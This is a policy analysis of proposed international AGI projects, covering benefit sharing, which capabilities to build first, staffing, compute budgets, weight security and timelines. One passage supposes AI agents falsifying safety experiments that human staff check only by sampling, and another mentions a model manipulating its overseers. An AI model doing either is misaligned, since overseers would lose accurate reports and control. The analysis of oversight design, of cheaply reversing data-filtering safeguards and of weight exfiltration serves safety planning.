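The other main objection in Ho and colleagues' paper is that a general-purpose system spreads dangerous abilities along with useful ones. A model that helps a laboratory design vaccines may also help someone design a pathogen, and one that finds security flaws in a hospital's software could find them for an attacker. Ho and colleagues worry particularly about systems meant to protect against dangerous AI, because these would have to be very capable themselves.

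Ho and colleagues suggest excluding states likely to use AI for non-peaceful purposes, or requiring every recipient to accept common rules. This would address the risk from some hostile governments, but not from a criminal in a country that follows the rules. For individual users, Dennis and colleagues favour "structured access", in which the developer keeps the weights and limits how customers can use or modify the model. The developer could then monitor use and cut off a customer whose activity raised concern.

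Structured access reduces the danger but doesn't remove it, since users could still get round the restrictions or copy the model through its answers. Releasing a weaker model offers limited reassurance too, because a weaker version of a superhuman system might still be far more capable than any of today's models. Brundage is unsure whether open weights should always be limited to weaker models, since advanced AI might eventually make society more resilient. Nobody can recall published weights, so it would be prudent to improve the defences before publishing them.

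The developer would also need a separate safety case for each form of distribution, because a model that trained staff can use safely inside a guarded building may not be safe for millions of strangers to use. Publishing a checked discovery would usually require the least evidence, offering remote access to the model would require more, and releasing its weights would require the most. A benefit mandate could require the developer to release each result in the safest form that still gave people most of its value. For a new medicine, that might be the formula and trial data, without access to the model that designed it.

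Controls would also protect the countries that receive shared AI. If somebody used it to cause an epidemic, poorer countries might suffer most, because they have fewer resources for prevention and response. Their governments therefore have reason to want strict controls on dangerous uses, as long as the developer does not use the danger as an excuse to withhold everything else.

### Benefits as a reason to comply

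MacAskill describes the terms for non-members as "meant to be an enforcement mechanism". A treaty binds only the states that join it, and a state outside could steal the project's weights or cut corners on safety to compete. Sharing benefits with such a state gives it a reason not to, because it could lose them. The benefits need not depend on building AGI. MIRI, which wants a halt, would offer states that joined access to supervised computing clusters, safe AI applications and technical assistance. States that stayed out would face import bans on their AI services and lose access to advanced chips. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a similar combination of shared benefits and restrictions on trading AI products with states without a safety certificate.

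*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to show why the gap between winning and losing matters. In its model, two states each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If there is no catastrophe, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the "winner's advantage" and runs from 0 to 1. When W is 1, the loser gets nothing. When W is 0.7, the loser gets 0.3, and a mutual pause can become stable even if the states think a catastrophe would be somewhat less bad than they would have to think when W is 1. A credible promise to share benefits is one way to lower W.

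Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, reaches a related result for companies. In the paper's main scenario, three competing laboratories have a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe, compared with 4.1% if they all follow a common rule on how much computing power goes to capability research. The model has two causes of racing, one of which is the contest for commercial leadership. Removing that contest closes over 90% of the gap if it is removed first, or 65% when averaged over both orders of removal. The scenario is illustrative, not a forecast, and governments also compete for military power, but the results support the idea that dividing the prize in advance can reduce the incentive to race.

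The benefits would have to be largest for the states most able to build a rival. In an invented example, winning the race to advanced AI is worth 100 to a state, and its own project has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, which would be a loss of 100. A state with a 40% chance of winning expects to gain 40 and lose 15, so it will stay out only for a reward worth more than 25. A state with a 10% chance of winning expects to lose more than it gains, so it needs no reward. The reward works only if the state would lose it by racing.

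The profit formula in Intelsat for AGI pays according to population and the number of countries, regardless of whether they could train a frontier model. In the earlier illustration, China would receive about $1 billion a year as a non-member in good standing. Roussel and colleagues mention that the Chinese company Alibaba announced over $53 billion of investment in 2025 as part of a plan to reach superintelligence. A $1 billion dividend would hardly persuade China to stop, so trade and access to models would have to matter much more.

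China might care most about its security. *AGI and World Government*, a note in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), argues that because the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government, countries outside it should receive credible reassurances about their sovereignty as well as major benefits. A written commitment might not be enough if the project later had overwhelming power. Joining could protect China more, since it would then have some influence and could buy frontier chips, but the other members would have to trust it with those chips.

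Justen's *Sharing the AI Windfall* (2024) distinguishes sharing benefits from sharing power, though it concedes the distinction is fuzzy. Medicine and money are mostly benefits, while model weights and chips mostly give power. Dennis and colleagues cite research suggesting that sharing AI technology with a lagging state could make a race worse, because that state might then think it could win. The developer should therefore prefer rewards that make compliance more valuable without making defection easier.

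Recipients would also have to believe the promise to share benefits. Dennis and colleagues report that only five of 31 wealthy countries exceeded the United Nations target for foreign aid in 2023. OpenAI originally capped its investors' returns and promised anything above the cap to a non-profit, but by early 2025 it was reportedly planning to abandon that structure. The Intelsat for AGI treaty has a similar weakness because it is only interim. A country could give up its own project now and see its share renegotiated just as the profits became large. A stronger treaty would guarantee the share under any later arrangement.

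Members could also abuse the power to withhold benefits. Under MacAskill's draft, members decide whether a non-member is in good standing and might use that decision to win an unrelated dispute about trade or territory. Even a justified penalty would hurt people who had no part in their government's decision to train a forbidden model.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh offer a reasonable basis for limiting such penalties. They find that human rights support a claim to technology most strongly when people lack essentials such as food or medicine, and that this support ends once those needs are met. A treaty could therefore make life-saving discoveries available to everyone, whatever their government did, and make profits, chips and commercial access depend on compliance. A government that broke the limit would still face a large penalty, but its citizens would keep access to discoveries such as vaccines.

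## Should the mandate say which capabilities are built first?

A compute limit applies to a system regardless of what it can do. A mandate could also tell the developer which capabilities to build early and which to leave until last. Two of the main proposals do this. MacAskill would restrict AI that does AI research and promote AI that helps people make decisions, while MAGIC would build narrow scientific systems before general ones.

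### MacAskill's argument

In a note for Forethought on differential development, MacAskill expects capabilities to grow at an ever-increasing rate once AI can fully automate AI research and development (AI R&D). Developers could move quickly from systems that are easy to control to a superintelligence that might be very hard to control. Society would have little time to respond to each new technology, and whoever had a small lead could turn it into a decisive one. He thinks these dangers come mainly from the acceleration, so he considers AI R&D the most worrying capability.

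People would not think much faster during such a period. MacAskill therefore wants AI abilities that improve human decisions to come first, such as forecasting and finding agreements. He calls these abilities "artificial wisdom". Systems that have them could also help people reason about ethical problems, such as how to treat AI that might be sentient, or quickly teach officials about a new technology. Governments could encourage this work with grants and prizes, promise in advance to buy the results, or have the international project build the systems itself.

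Some of these systems would be worth giving to a rival. For example, the United States and an adversary would both gain if each had AI that was good at finding mutually beneficial treaties. Companies outside the project could also keep doing profitable frontier work, so they would have less reason to oppose it.

The case for singling out AI R&D depends on whether automating it would cause such a sharp acceleration. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, describe two ways this could happen, both of which they call speculative. AI agents might improve their own algorithms and so become better at improving them, or they might generate training data, learn from it and then generate better data. MacAskill writes in a footnote to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* that he now gives more weight to the possibility that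 an explosion driven by software alone would be relatively muted. In that case, a mandate would have less reason to treat AI R&D more strictly than, say, hacking. The case for promoting artificial wisdom would weaken less, because better forecasts and agreements would be useful at any speed.

### Where he would draw the line

Under the Forethought note's proposal, the project's monopoly would cover only training runs above a compute threshold. The runs would also have to be aimed at AI that can meaningfully automate machine-learning research or chip design, or produce another potentially catastrophic technology, such as an engineered pathogen. The test in a draft treaty by the same author, also published by Forethought, mentions only AI R&D.

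MacAskill offers two versions of the rule. In one, as in the draft treaty, a company needs permission for any run above the threshold. In the other, companies don't need permission, but making a large model that meaningfully improves the automation of AI R&D is illegal. He considers the first more restrictive and the second riskier. Either way, he expects so few companies to train at this scale that the project could audit their models during training or place supervisors inside the companies. He compares the rule to laws against financial fraud, which governments enforce without being able to define every fraud. But courts usually deal with fraud after it has happened. If this rule were enforced the same way, the forbidden model would already exist and somebody might have copied it.

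The threshold of 10^27 FLOP in MacAskill's draft treaty looks too high. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Those models would fall below the threshold by more than a factor of ten, however good they were at AI research. The draft lets the project change the threshold as methods improve, but lowering it would bring in more companies, and MacAskill's argument that the rule is enforceable depends on there being only a handful.

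A test based on purpose is also easy to get around. AI research consists largely of writing and running software, so a company could honestly claim to be training a better programmer and still end up with a better AI researcher. The draft treaty improves on this by basing the test on what ability the company is giving the model, but inspectors would then need a definition of that ability, which a reader of MacAskill's note asked him for.

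Clymer and colleagues propose two thresholds, which they describe as "communication tools, not triggers for action". A laboratory crosses the first when it would lose more productivity by giving up its AI agents than by laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. A laboratory that would lose 30% without the agents and 40% without half the staff has not crossed it. This threshold is fairly concrete, but it describes how one laboratory uses a model, and nobody can measure it until the model is in use. AI crosses the second when agents can quickly reach catastrophic abilities, for example within a year, with little human help and less than 100 times the compute that frontier developers use for training. Inspectors could hardly test that directly without letting the agents try.

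A more practical rule would cap outside models' performance on AI research tasks. Inspectors could check this during training, but they would have to keep replacing the tasks as models mastered them. A company would also need some way to build the useful abilities without exceeding the cap. In Forethought's overview of its series, MacAskill writes that he is uncertain whether his approach is technically feasible.

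### MAGIC's narrow systems

MAGIC would avoid much of this difficulty by starting with systems that can do only one kind of work. Hausenloy and colleagues expect its first results to be scientific breakthroughs that extend those of AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. MAGIC could share each result with every member at little or no extra cost. It would move on to general-purpose systems only if it judged its existing ones safe enough.

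The order is not entirely clear, because another part of the same proposal has MAGIC experimenting with the largest general models from the beginning to look for safer designs. MAGIC could run both programmes at once, but the treaty would have to decide which had priority for computing power.

A model trained only on protein sequences cannot write software or manipulate its overseers, which is the main advantage of building such models first. But people could still misuse specialised biology models to help design new pathogens, as Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*.

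Many narrow systems would not need an exclusive developer either. The largest model that Maiwald and colleagues trained has 3 billion parameters and processed about 315 billion tokens. Training it took about 5.7 × 10^21 FLOP, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter for each token. That is roughly 1/175 of MAGIC's limit, so outside laboratories could legally build such a model. MAGIC would add most where a narrow system needed much more compute. Some systems may need it, since OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* describes predictable gains from training larger versions of a specialised protein model on more data.

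### General models in protein design

General-purpose models can now do some of the work that MAGIC would give to narrow ones. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that GPT-6 models had used reasoning and code to design proteins. The protein company Onava tested the designs in its laboratory.

In the first experiment, GPT-6.2 designed small proteins to attach to five targets. Specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences needed to make each protein and chose which candidates to test. Of 322 candidates, 35 attached to their targets. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, compares this rate with the one in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised model that generates protein shapes. The table also includes two tests that OpenAI ran on computers, with figures from oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6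 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), a Japanese summary.

| Task | General-purpose model | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|
| Design small proteins that attach to a target (laboratory) | 10.9% (GPT-6.2, with specialised help) | 19% (RFdiffusion, in a separate study) |
| Design a protein around a fixed structural feature (computer) | 43.7% (an internal OpenAI model) | 27.8% (RFdiffusion) |
| Predict how a small molecule fits a protein (computer) | 93% (GPT-6.2) | 50% (DiffDock-L) |

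Of the 35 proteins that succeeded in the laboratory, 18 attached to the same target and only one attached to the hardest. The models did better at redesigning existing molecules. When they rewrote the binding loops of six small antibodies, 128 of the 182 new versions attached to their target.

The computer results deserve less weight. OpenAI acknowledges that the models may have memorised parts of some benchmarks, and it warned in its earlier work with Retro Biosciences that computer tests of protein models often have limited value. Attaching to a target is only an early step towards a medicine, which must also be stable, effective and safe.

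These results make MAGIC's order harder to defend politically, though not obsolete. If general models keep improving at this work, members waiting for cures will press MAGIC to skip the narrow stage. But oaoage reports that OpenAI's models are still weak at predicting a whole structure from a sequence, the task AlphaFold was built for. The first experiment, which combined a general model with specialised tools, also suggests a compromise. MAGIC could have an existing general model direct new narrow systems, and get some of the benefit without training a stronger one.

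### Can developers train the abilities apart?

MacAskill's plan needs large models that are good at some things and bad at others. The leading models have mostly become better at both. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra set records in mathematics and science and also met the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes an earlier OpenAI model that excelled at carrying out protein-design work and outscored every previously tested model on three of SecureBio's four tests of biological knowledge. But abilities that improve together when developers pursue many at once might still be separable if a developer tried to build only some of them.

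*Anthropic releases Opus 4.7* reproduces Anthropic's 2026 statement that it had experimented with ways to "differentially reduce" the model's cyber abilities during training. Mowshowitz's *Opus 4.7 Part 1* reports that the model was more capable overall than its predecessor but about the same at cybersecurity. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding* notes that it improved at programming, which is closely related to hacking. These results are encouraging, but measuring the experiment's effect would require a comparison with a model trained the same way without it.

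Researchers have made more controlled comparisons by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. Maiwald and colleagues, some of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, trained protein models of several sizes with and without viral proteins and tested how well each predicted the effects of mutations. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the filtered ones improved 99% as much as the unfiltered ones on non-viral proteins, but only 36% as much on viral proteins. On average, then, filtering worked better in larger models. Most of the loss came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, while the family that includes influenza showed almost none.

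The separation was also cheap to undo. Further training on the missing viral proteins restored the largest model's lost performance for less than $80 of computing time, using less than half a percent of its original training compute. Language models have the same weakness. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed documents related to biological threats from a language model's training data. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that someone with suitable data could reverse that safeguard for less than $100.

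Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, put the dangerous knowledge in a removable part of the model. They added small modules to a language model, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. When the model trained on virology papers, the virology module always learned from them, but the rest of the model did so only some of the time. Much of the knowledge therefore ended up in the module, and switching the module off removed it. The results closely matched those of training a separate filtered model for each combination of abilities, at a fifth of the training cost. In models of up to 5 billion parameters, removal worked better as size increased.

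Removal was still far from complete. In a simpler experiment with children's stories, a model with one module switched off predicted stories on the removed topic about as well as an ordinary model 61% of the way through training. Roland and colleagues also warn that it may be impossible to cleanly separate a dangerous ability from a useful one when the two overlap heavily.

AI R&D overlaps with useful abilities much more than virology does. A developer could filter out papers on machine learning, but the model would still learn programming, statistics and how to plan experiments. Such skills are useful elsewhere too, and OpenAI's models use reasoning and code to design proteins. Artificial wisdom is not clearly separate from AI R&D either, because a system that forecasts AI progress has to understand AI research. Experiments so far have mostly tested whether fields of knowledge can be separated,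 so they support a restriction on pathogen design better than one on AI R&D.

### What follows for each mandate

If useful abilities could be reliably separated from forbidden ones, a safety-only mandate would not have to stop all useful progress at the limit. The members could license companies to train forecasting or medical systems above it, and the institute would check that these systems lacked the forbidden abilities. If the abilities could not be separated, people would have only existing general models and whatever narrow systems fit under the limit.

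A gated developer could set different gates for different abilities and leave AI R&D until last. The safety case for a large forecasting system would then have to show that the system could not do AI R&D and that nobody could easily teach it to. If abilities could not be separated within a general model, any such model that was better at forecasting would probably be better at AI R&D too, and would have to pass the strictest gate. MAGIC could still begin with narrow systems by training different models on different data.

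A benefit mandate would gain the most from separable capabilities. Four removable modules allow 16 combinations, so the developer could offer a vaccine laboratory a model with virology but not hacking, and a software company one with hacking but not virology. Rathi and Radford, in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), similarly suggest giving the public a filtered model and trusted users the full one. The developer would have to keep the weights to itself, since recipients could otherwise restore the missing capabilities. If it could not separate the capabilities, it would have to rely on monitoring and usage limits, or share the model's discoveries instead of the model.

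The founders would probably have to write the treaty before anyone knew how well useful capabilities can be separated from AI R&D skills in frontier models. They could still tell the developer to start with narrow scientific systems and with forecasting and negotiation tools based on existing models, since neither requires a stronger general model. An exemption for larger useful systems should wait until a developer has trained a model of similar capability without AI R&D skills, and skilled testers have tried and failed to restore those skills.

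## What staff, computing power and security would each mandate need?

Most of the work in a mandate would take scarce specialists and a lot of computing power. One example is training a large model that lacks AI R&D skills, then paying experts to try to restore them. Neither MAGIC nor Intelsat for AGI includes a headcount or a total budget, so the best figures come from plans for international AI laboratories that would compete with other developers. The most relevant argument about recruitment comes from much older work on atomic energy.

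### The recruitment argument of 1946

In January 1946, a US government committee asked how the world could control atomic energy, and put the question to five consultants, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), better known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, proposed an Atomic Development Authority that alone would carry out the dangerous kinds of atomic work. It rejected the usual idea of letting each country develop atomic energy and sending inspectors to check that nobody was making bombs. The proposed authority is a close historical model for an exclusive AI developer, although governments never created it.

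Staffing was one reason the consultants wanted the Authority to do research and development as well as inspection. Barnard and colleagues cite an estimate that a single diffusion plant for enriching uranium would need 300 inspectors. These inspectors would have to question people of every rank and keep track of where scientists, and probably students, were working. The consultants doubted that able people would want a job that was largely auditing and looking for bad faith, and called the motive it offered "pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task". They thought an Authority that also did research and development would be much more likely to attract good staff. Its inspectors would also know what to look for, since nobody can search intelligently for a factory that works on a principle they have never heard of.

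The recruitment half of this argument hardly counts against a safety-only mandate, because the developer's staff would do research. Working out what happens inside a neural network is an open scientific problem, and many able people already choose to work on it. The argument counts more against MIRI's halt, whose international body would mostly check how other people were using their chips. It would also apply to Miotti and Wasil's version of MAGIC if the staff spent most of their time enforcing compute limits and running shutdown drills.

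The other half, about knowledge, is more of a problem. A secret project might train stronger systems with methods that the institute's staff had never tried at scale. The staff could study new methods in small experiments, but after ten years few of them would have run a very large training job. Some engineers also want to build the strongest models and would not join an institute that couldn't. Centre for Future Generations' *CERN for AI*, a 2024 plan for a European laboratory, attributes the flow of academics into AI companies largely to their wish to test ideas at larger scales. A safety-only institute could offer such people plenty of computing power, but not the chance to build the next model. The treaty would have closed the legal alternatives, so a few of them might be tempted to join an illegal project.

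All this evidence is the judgement of five consultants about an organisation that never existed. It is a good reason to give a safety institute hard scientific problems and large computers, but it only weakly supports letting the institute build stronger systems.

Ho and colleagues worry about the opposite outcome, in which a safety institute recruits so many safety experts that AI companies lose their own. A monopoly would reduce this problem, but companies would still run existing models for their customers and need people who could spot when something went wrong. Ho and colleagues suggest dual appointments, which would suit a safety-only institute well because it would be studying those same models.

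### MAGIC's staff rules

Hausenloy and colleagues expect MAGIC to attract leading researchers with its reputation, funding and exclusive computing resources, and with the work itself. But the security rules they propose might deter many of the same people. Staff would have to pass background checks and accept compartmentalized work and monitoring of their private lives. They cite checks on nuclear scientists' finances, psychological fitness and personal connections as a precedent. Staff could go to prison for disclosing classified information, and could not work on similar AI projects after leaving.

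These rules are very hard to combine with dual appointments. A researcher who split her week between MAGIC and a company would regularly carry knowledge between them, and the non-compete clause might well forbid her company job. To allow dual appointments, the developer would have to apply the strictest rules to only some jobs. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a division for a European laboratory. Outside partners could join programmes in a lower security tier, while work with dangerous uses would almost always stay with in-house teams. A safety-only institute could probably do much of its testing of existing models in the lower tier, but a gated developer would have to keep most work on its next model in the upper one.

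The non-compete clause would also be harsher under a monopoly than in an ordinary industry. The treaty would already prevent former employees from building frontier systems elsewhere, so the clause would mainly keep them out of legal work on smaller models. Someone who left after ten years at MAGIC might be unable to practise their profession. A ban of a year or two on full pay would be fairer, and paying for it would probably hurt MAGIC less than losing the recruits a longer ban would deter.

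The Manhattan Project is a poor example of the secrecy MAGIC would need. Hausenloy and colleagues cite it as evidence that such secrecy is achievable, since the US military hid the project's nature from the public from 1942 to 1946 although 130,000 people worked on it at its peak. But Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave details of the bomb to the Soviet Union, and that kind of theft would be the greatest threat to MAGIC.

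Their alternative, a network of fewer than ten coordinated labs, would make recruitment easier because more researchers could stay in their own countries. They point out that AI researchers can work remotely. But remote connections and additional sites would give spies more ways to gain access.

An international developer would have a large pool to recruit from. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a plan for mid-sized economies from Oxford and other institutions, reports that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers came from or worked in countries other than the United States and China. That figure includes people settled in California, so it does not show how many would move. In Forethought's plan, MacAskill expects an international project to attract some Americans who would be reluctant to work for their own government,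 and to make them more willing to accept arduous security.

Members will want their own nationals on the staff, and *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* recommended this for the Authority. But the developer should be careful about setting nationality quotas. According to Petropoulos and colleagues, the EU's supercomputing body, EuroHPC, imposed nationality requirements and restrictive hiring conditions on itself. By the end of 2023 it had only 36 staff, which it blamed on a shortage of specialists and of administrators to hire them.

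### Extra jobs under a benefit mandate

A benefit developer that built its own systems would need the same researchers and engineers as a gated developer, plus people to make the results useful. Petropoulos and colleagues say the laboratory they propose would need a dedicated product team if it ran models for customers itself. They would rather it license the weights of most of its restricted models to trusted companies, which would serve customers, and keep only the models that raised extreme security concerns. Licensing would reduce the number of staff the laboratory needed, but more organizations would hold copies of the weights.

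They also want "systems engineers" to look for problems that the laboratory's research could solve. DARPA, the American military research agency, spent 7–9% of its research budget on such people in 2017. The same share of a staff of 3,000 would be 210 to 270 people. A worldwide benefit mandate would need development specialists too. Even if the developer paid other organisations to build infrastructure and train people, it would need staff who could choose those organisations well and notice when a programme was failing.

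Under Intelsat for AGI, the project would hire companies to develop its AI, so its own staff could be much smaller. But it would still have to judge the contractors' work. Barnard and colleagues thought that a controlling agency had to know as much about operations as the operators did. By that standard, the project would have to compete with its contractors for experts.

### AI agents as staff

The developer could also use AI agents for research that would otherwise need many more people. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured how well AI models design experiments on a fixed problem and draw conclusions from the results, which is one part of a researcher's job. They recruited 24 experts for eight tasks typical of frontier AI research and used the best human attempt at each task as the baseline. A model that reached the same score with half the experimental computing power would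 count as twice as good.

Jaffe and Sherburn found that the leading models' performance on this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. If the trend continues, an institute could learn more and more from a fixed number of chips by letting models plan the experiments.

The computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows how much skilled work AI agents can already take over. Mathematicians had expected the work to take years, but Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that dozens of Claude agents finished it in 11 days, proving 30,300 theorems. The proof has 13 million lines of code, over five times as many as the shared library of checked mathematics it builds on.

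A proof checker could test every step of that work, so nobody had to trust the agents. Most alignment research has no such checker, so somebody has to judge whether an experiment measured deception or whether a proposal is worth trying. Models are much worse at this. Anthropic built the TASTE benchmark from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and compared models' preferences with those of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5, the best model tested, scored 60% at its highest effort setting, compared with about 50% for guessing. The researchers' own judgements are not very consistent either, since Anthropic estimates that other humans would agree with the benchmark's answers 77% of the time. A developer would probably need fewer people to run experiments, but it would still need experienced people to choose which experiments to run.

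If the developer replaced too many people with AI agents, it would depend on the systems it was supposed to judge. In an invented example, agents run 1,000 safety experiments a week, and human staff have time to repeat 20 of them, chosen at random. The staff would have a 64% chance of repeating at least one falsified experiment if the agents had falsified 5% of the results, but only a 2% chance if the agents had falsified just the most important result. The developer should therefore employ enough people to repeat every experiment on which a safety case depends.

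A safety-only institute would have some advantage here because its agents would stay at the level of existing models, so its staff could spend years learning their weaknesses. Under a gated mandate, the most useful assistant would often be the new model waiting for approval. The treaty could allow only models that had already passed a gate to work on the next model's safety case. That would slow the work, but it would prevent a model from helping to write its own safety case.

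### Computing power and money

The most detailed budget is in the 2024 plan by the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. Its laboratory would employ 3,000 people at an average of €500,000 a year and buy 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips. The total is €31.5 billion over three years, or €10.5 billion a year. By comparison, CERN costs its members a little over a billion Swiss francs a year. In 2025, Petropoulos and colleagues kept the estimate at €30–35 billion.

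The think tank's laboratory would compete with AI companies, which a safety-only institute would not have to do. The last column of the table shows what such an institute would cost with the same staff and, purely as an illustration, a tenth of the computing power.

| Cost over three years | The think tank's laboratory | Same staff, a tenth of the computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | €13 billion | €1.3 billion |
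| Connections between chips | €5 billion | €0.5 billion |
| Buildings, cooling and power equipment | €6.5 billion | €0.65 billion |
| Energy | €1.5 billion | €0.15 billion |
| Staff | €4.5 billion | €4.5 billion |
| Other operations | €1 billion | €1 billion |
| Total | €31.5 billion | €8.1 billion |

Salaries make up 14% of the laboratory's budget but more than half of the institute's. Safety research would therefore be fairly cheap by AI industry standards, and the institute could afford to pay very well. If it used many AI agents, it would shift some spending from salaries to chips.

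Estimates for frontier training vary widely. MacAskill wants Intelsat for AGI to fund training runs 3 or 10 times larger than would otherwise happen, so that the project has a decisive lead and can slow down at crucial moments. On existing trends, he expects the largest run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and he doubts that governments would readily invest that much, let alone $10 trillion.

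Abecassis and colleagues project much lower costs. They estimate that the leading training run will rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, growing by a factor of 2.4 each year. Two more years at that rate would bring it to $38 billion in 2030, about 4% of MacAskill's figure. Part of the gap may arise because they charge each run only for the share of the hardware's life it uses up. They also cite a forecast that a whole computing cluster could cost over $1 trillion by 2030.

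A lead in training compute would probably cost even less at present, since most 2026 Claude models were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, according to Jared Kaplan's statement. The next table extends Scher and colleagues' 2025 figures for Nvidia's H100 chips, at about $31,000 each, on the assumption that large clusters work as efficiently as small ones.

| Training run | Point of comparison | H100 chips needed to finish in ten weeks | Price of the chips |
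|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | MAGIC's limit for everyone else | 160 | $5 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | More than most 2026 Claude models | 16,000 | $500 million |
| 10^27 FLOP | The limit in MacAskill's draft treaty | 160,000 | $5 billion |
| 10^28 FLOP | Ten times that limit | 1.6 million | $50 billion |

A 10^27 FLOP training run would need about $5 billion in chips, which a coalition of rich countries could easily afford. Buildings, power and connections would nearly double that cost. The developer would also need computing power for experiments and failed attempts, and Kaplan still considers compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Even so, the first steps of a gated mandate would cost far less than a trillion dollars. MacAskill's main reason for larger runs is also weaker under a strict monopoly, because the developer would only have to stay ahead of secret projects.

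A gated developer would have to pay for chips while it waits, a cost the others mostly avoid. Petropoulos and colleagues put the average life of an AI chip at four years. If a gate stayed closed for a year, a quarter of that life would pass, and on the think tank's budget about €3.25 billion of chips would have aged without training the next model. This would give the developer's managers a financial reason to want the gate open. In the meantime, the developer could use the chips for safety research or rent them out, as Petropoulos and colleagues suggest for spare capacity. Buying chips for each step only after its gate opened would relieve the pressure more fully, but each step would take longer to begin.

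Under a benefit mandate, the cost would also grow with the number of users. Suppose a billion people each received 10,000 tokens a day from a model that used 100 billion parameters per token. The service would need 2 × 10^24 FLOP a day, by the usual estimate of two operations per parameter, and in 50 days it would use as much compute as a 10^26 FLOP training run. Customers could pay for some of this. A safety-only institute would have little to sell, so its members would have to fund it indefinitely. CERN's members commit for at least seven years, and a similar commitment would help an institute hire people for long projects.

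### Protecting the weights

A computer needs the model's weights in a usable form to answer questions. A research site can keep a few copies on machines with no internet connection. A service for the whole world would need copies in many data centres, all open to customer requests. Each one would add machines, software and staff that a thief could exploit. Ho and colleagues warn that such a service may be hard to secure against people trying to copy the weights.

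A rough calculation shows how much faster a thief could steal model weights from a site that sends out more data. Suppose the weights fill one terabyte. If a research site let only one gigabyte of data leave each day, a thief using that channel would need almost three years to extract them. A service that sent a billion answers a day, at two kilobytes each, would send out two terabytes daily. A thief who disguised the weights as 1% of that traffic would finish in 50 days.

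| | Safety-only mandate | Gated mandate | Benefit mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most dangerous thing to steal | Existing models and unpublished methods | A model stronger than any outside | The same, with more opportunities to steal it |
| Copies of the strongest weights | A few, for research | A few, for training and testing | Many, if the public can use the strongest model |
| Outside connections | Few or none | Few or none | Constant, for remote access |
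| People with some access | Researchers | Researchers and evaluators | Also operators, licensed companies and customers |

A safety-only institute would still be an attractive target. If the members ordered every company to hand over its best model, a single break-in could expose all the models. The institute could reduce that risk by leaving each model at its company's site and sending researchers there, which is another reason to use dual appointments.

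A gated developer would hold more dangerous weights but could keep them away from almost everyone. It would need its strongest protection in place before it trained the first dangerous model, as in Brundage's plan to put security first. A benefit developer would need the same protection during training, plus a way to serve customers without undoing that protection. It would be safest to keep the strongest model within the organization and offer the public weaker ones, but a treaty that promised everyone access to the strongest model would rule this out.

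International control also creates the risk that a member government will steal a model's weights. MacAskill would encrypt the weights, if that proves technically feasible, and divide them among the founding members. At least two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine he names, would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. This could stop one government from taking a stored model, but it would offer less protection for a model in daily use, which the members would already have decrypted. He would also put half of the data centres outside the United States and give the leaders of every founding member access to kill switches.

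Spreading the sites across several countries has a precedent. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* recommended it for atomic plants, so that no government could gain an advantage by seizing those on its own soil. It estimated that a country that seized its plants would need a year or more to produce enough weapons to matter in a war, which would give the others time to respond. A government that seized a data centre with an unlocked model might be able to use the model the same day. Spreading the data centres would therefore protect members from one another less than spreading atomic plants would have in 1946, and it would give outside thieves more places to try.

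## How fast could the developer move under each mandate?

The proposals imply very different dates for superintelligence, from as soon as a well-funded project could build it to perhaps not this century. But a treaty can't simply set a date, because better training methods gradually weaken any ban on large training runs while the developer waits.

### The intended timetables

*A Narrow Path* calls for a ban on superintelligence lasting at least 20 years. This minimum is not a schedule for GUARD, the plan's research body, and ControlAI does not promise that superintelligence will follow when the 20 years end.

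MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* proposes an even slower pace. Its halt would last as long as necessary, "be that years, decades, or centuries". During the halt, countries might run a joint scientific project to develop advanced AI slowly and cautiously. Narrow systems for biology and medicine could continue, and governments would permit more activities as scientists came to understand AI better. MIRI expects that justifying an end to the halt would take years or decades of focused work, and says the field lacks even a theoretical roadmap for doing so.

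MacAskill's Forethought plan would have the developer speed up at first, using larger training runs to gain a lead big enough to allow pauses. He accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, and would "gladly trade" an earlier date for more control over development. He has short pauses in mind, and thinks that even being able to stop for a few months at a time could be hugely valuable once AI is rapidly improving AI.

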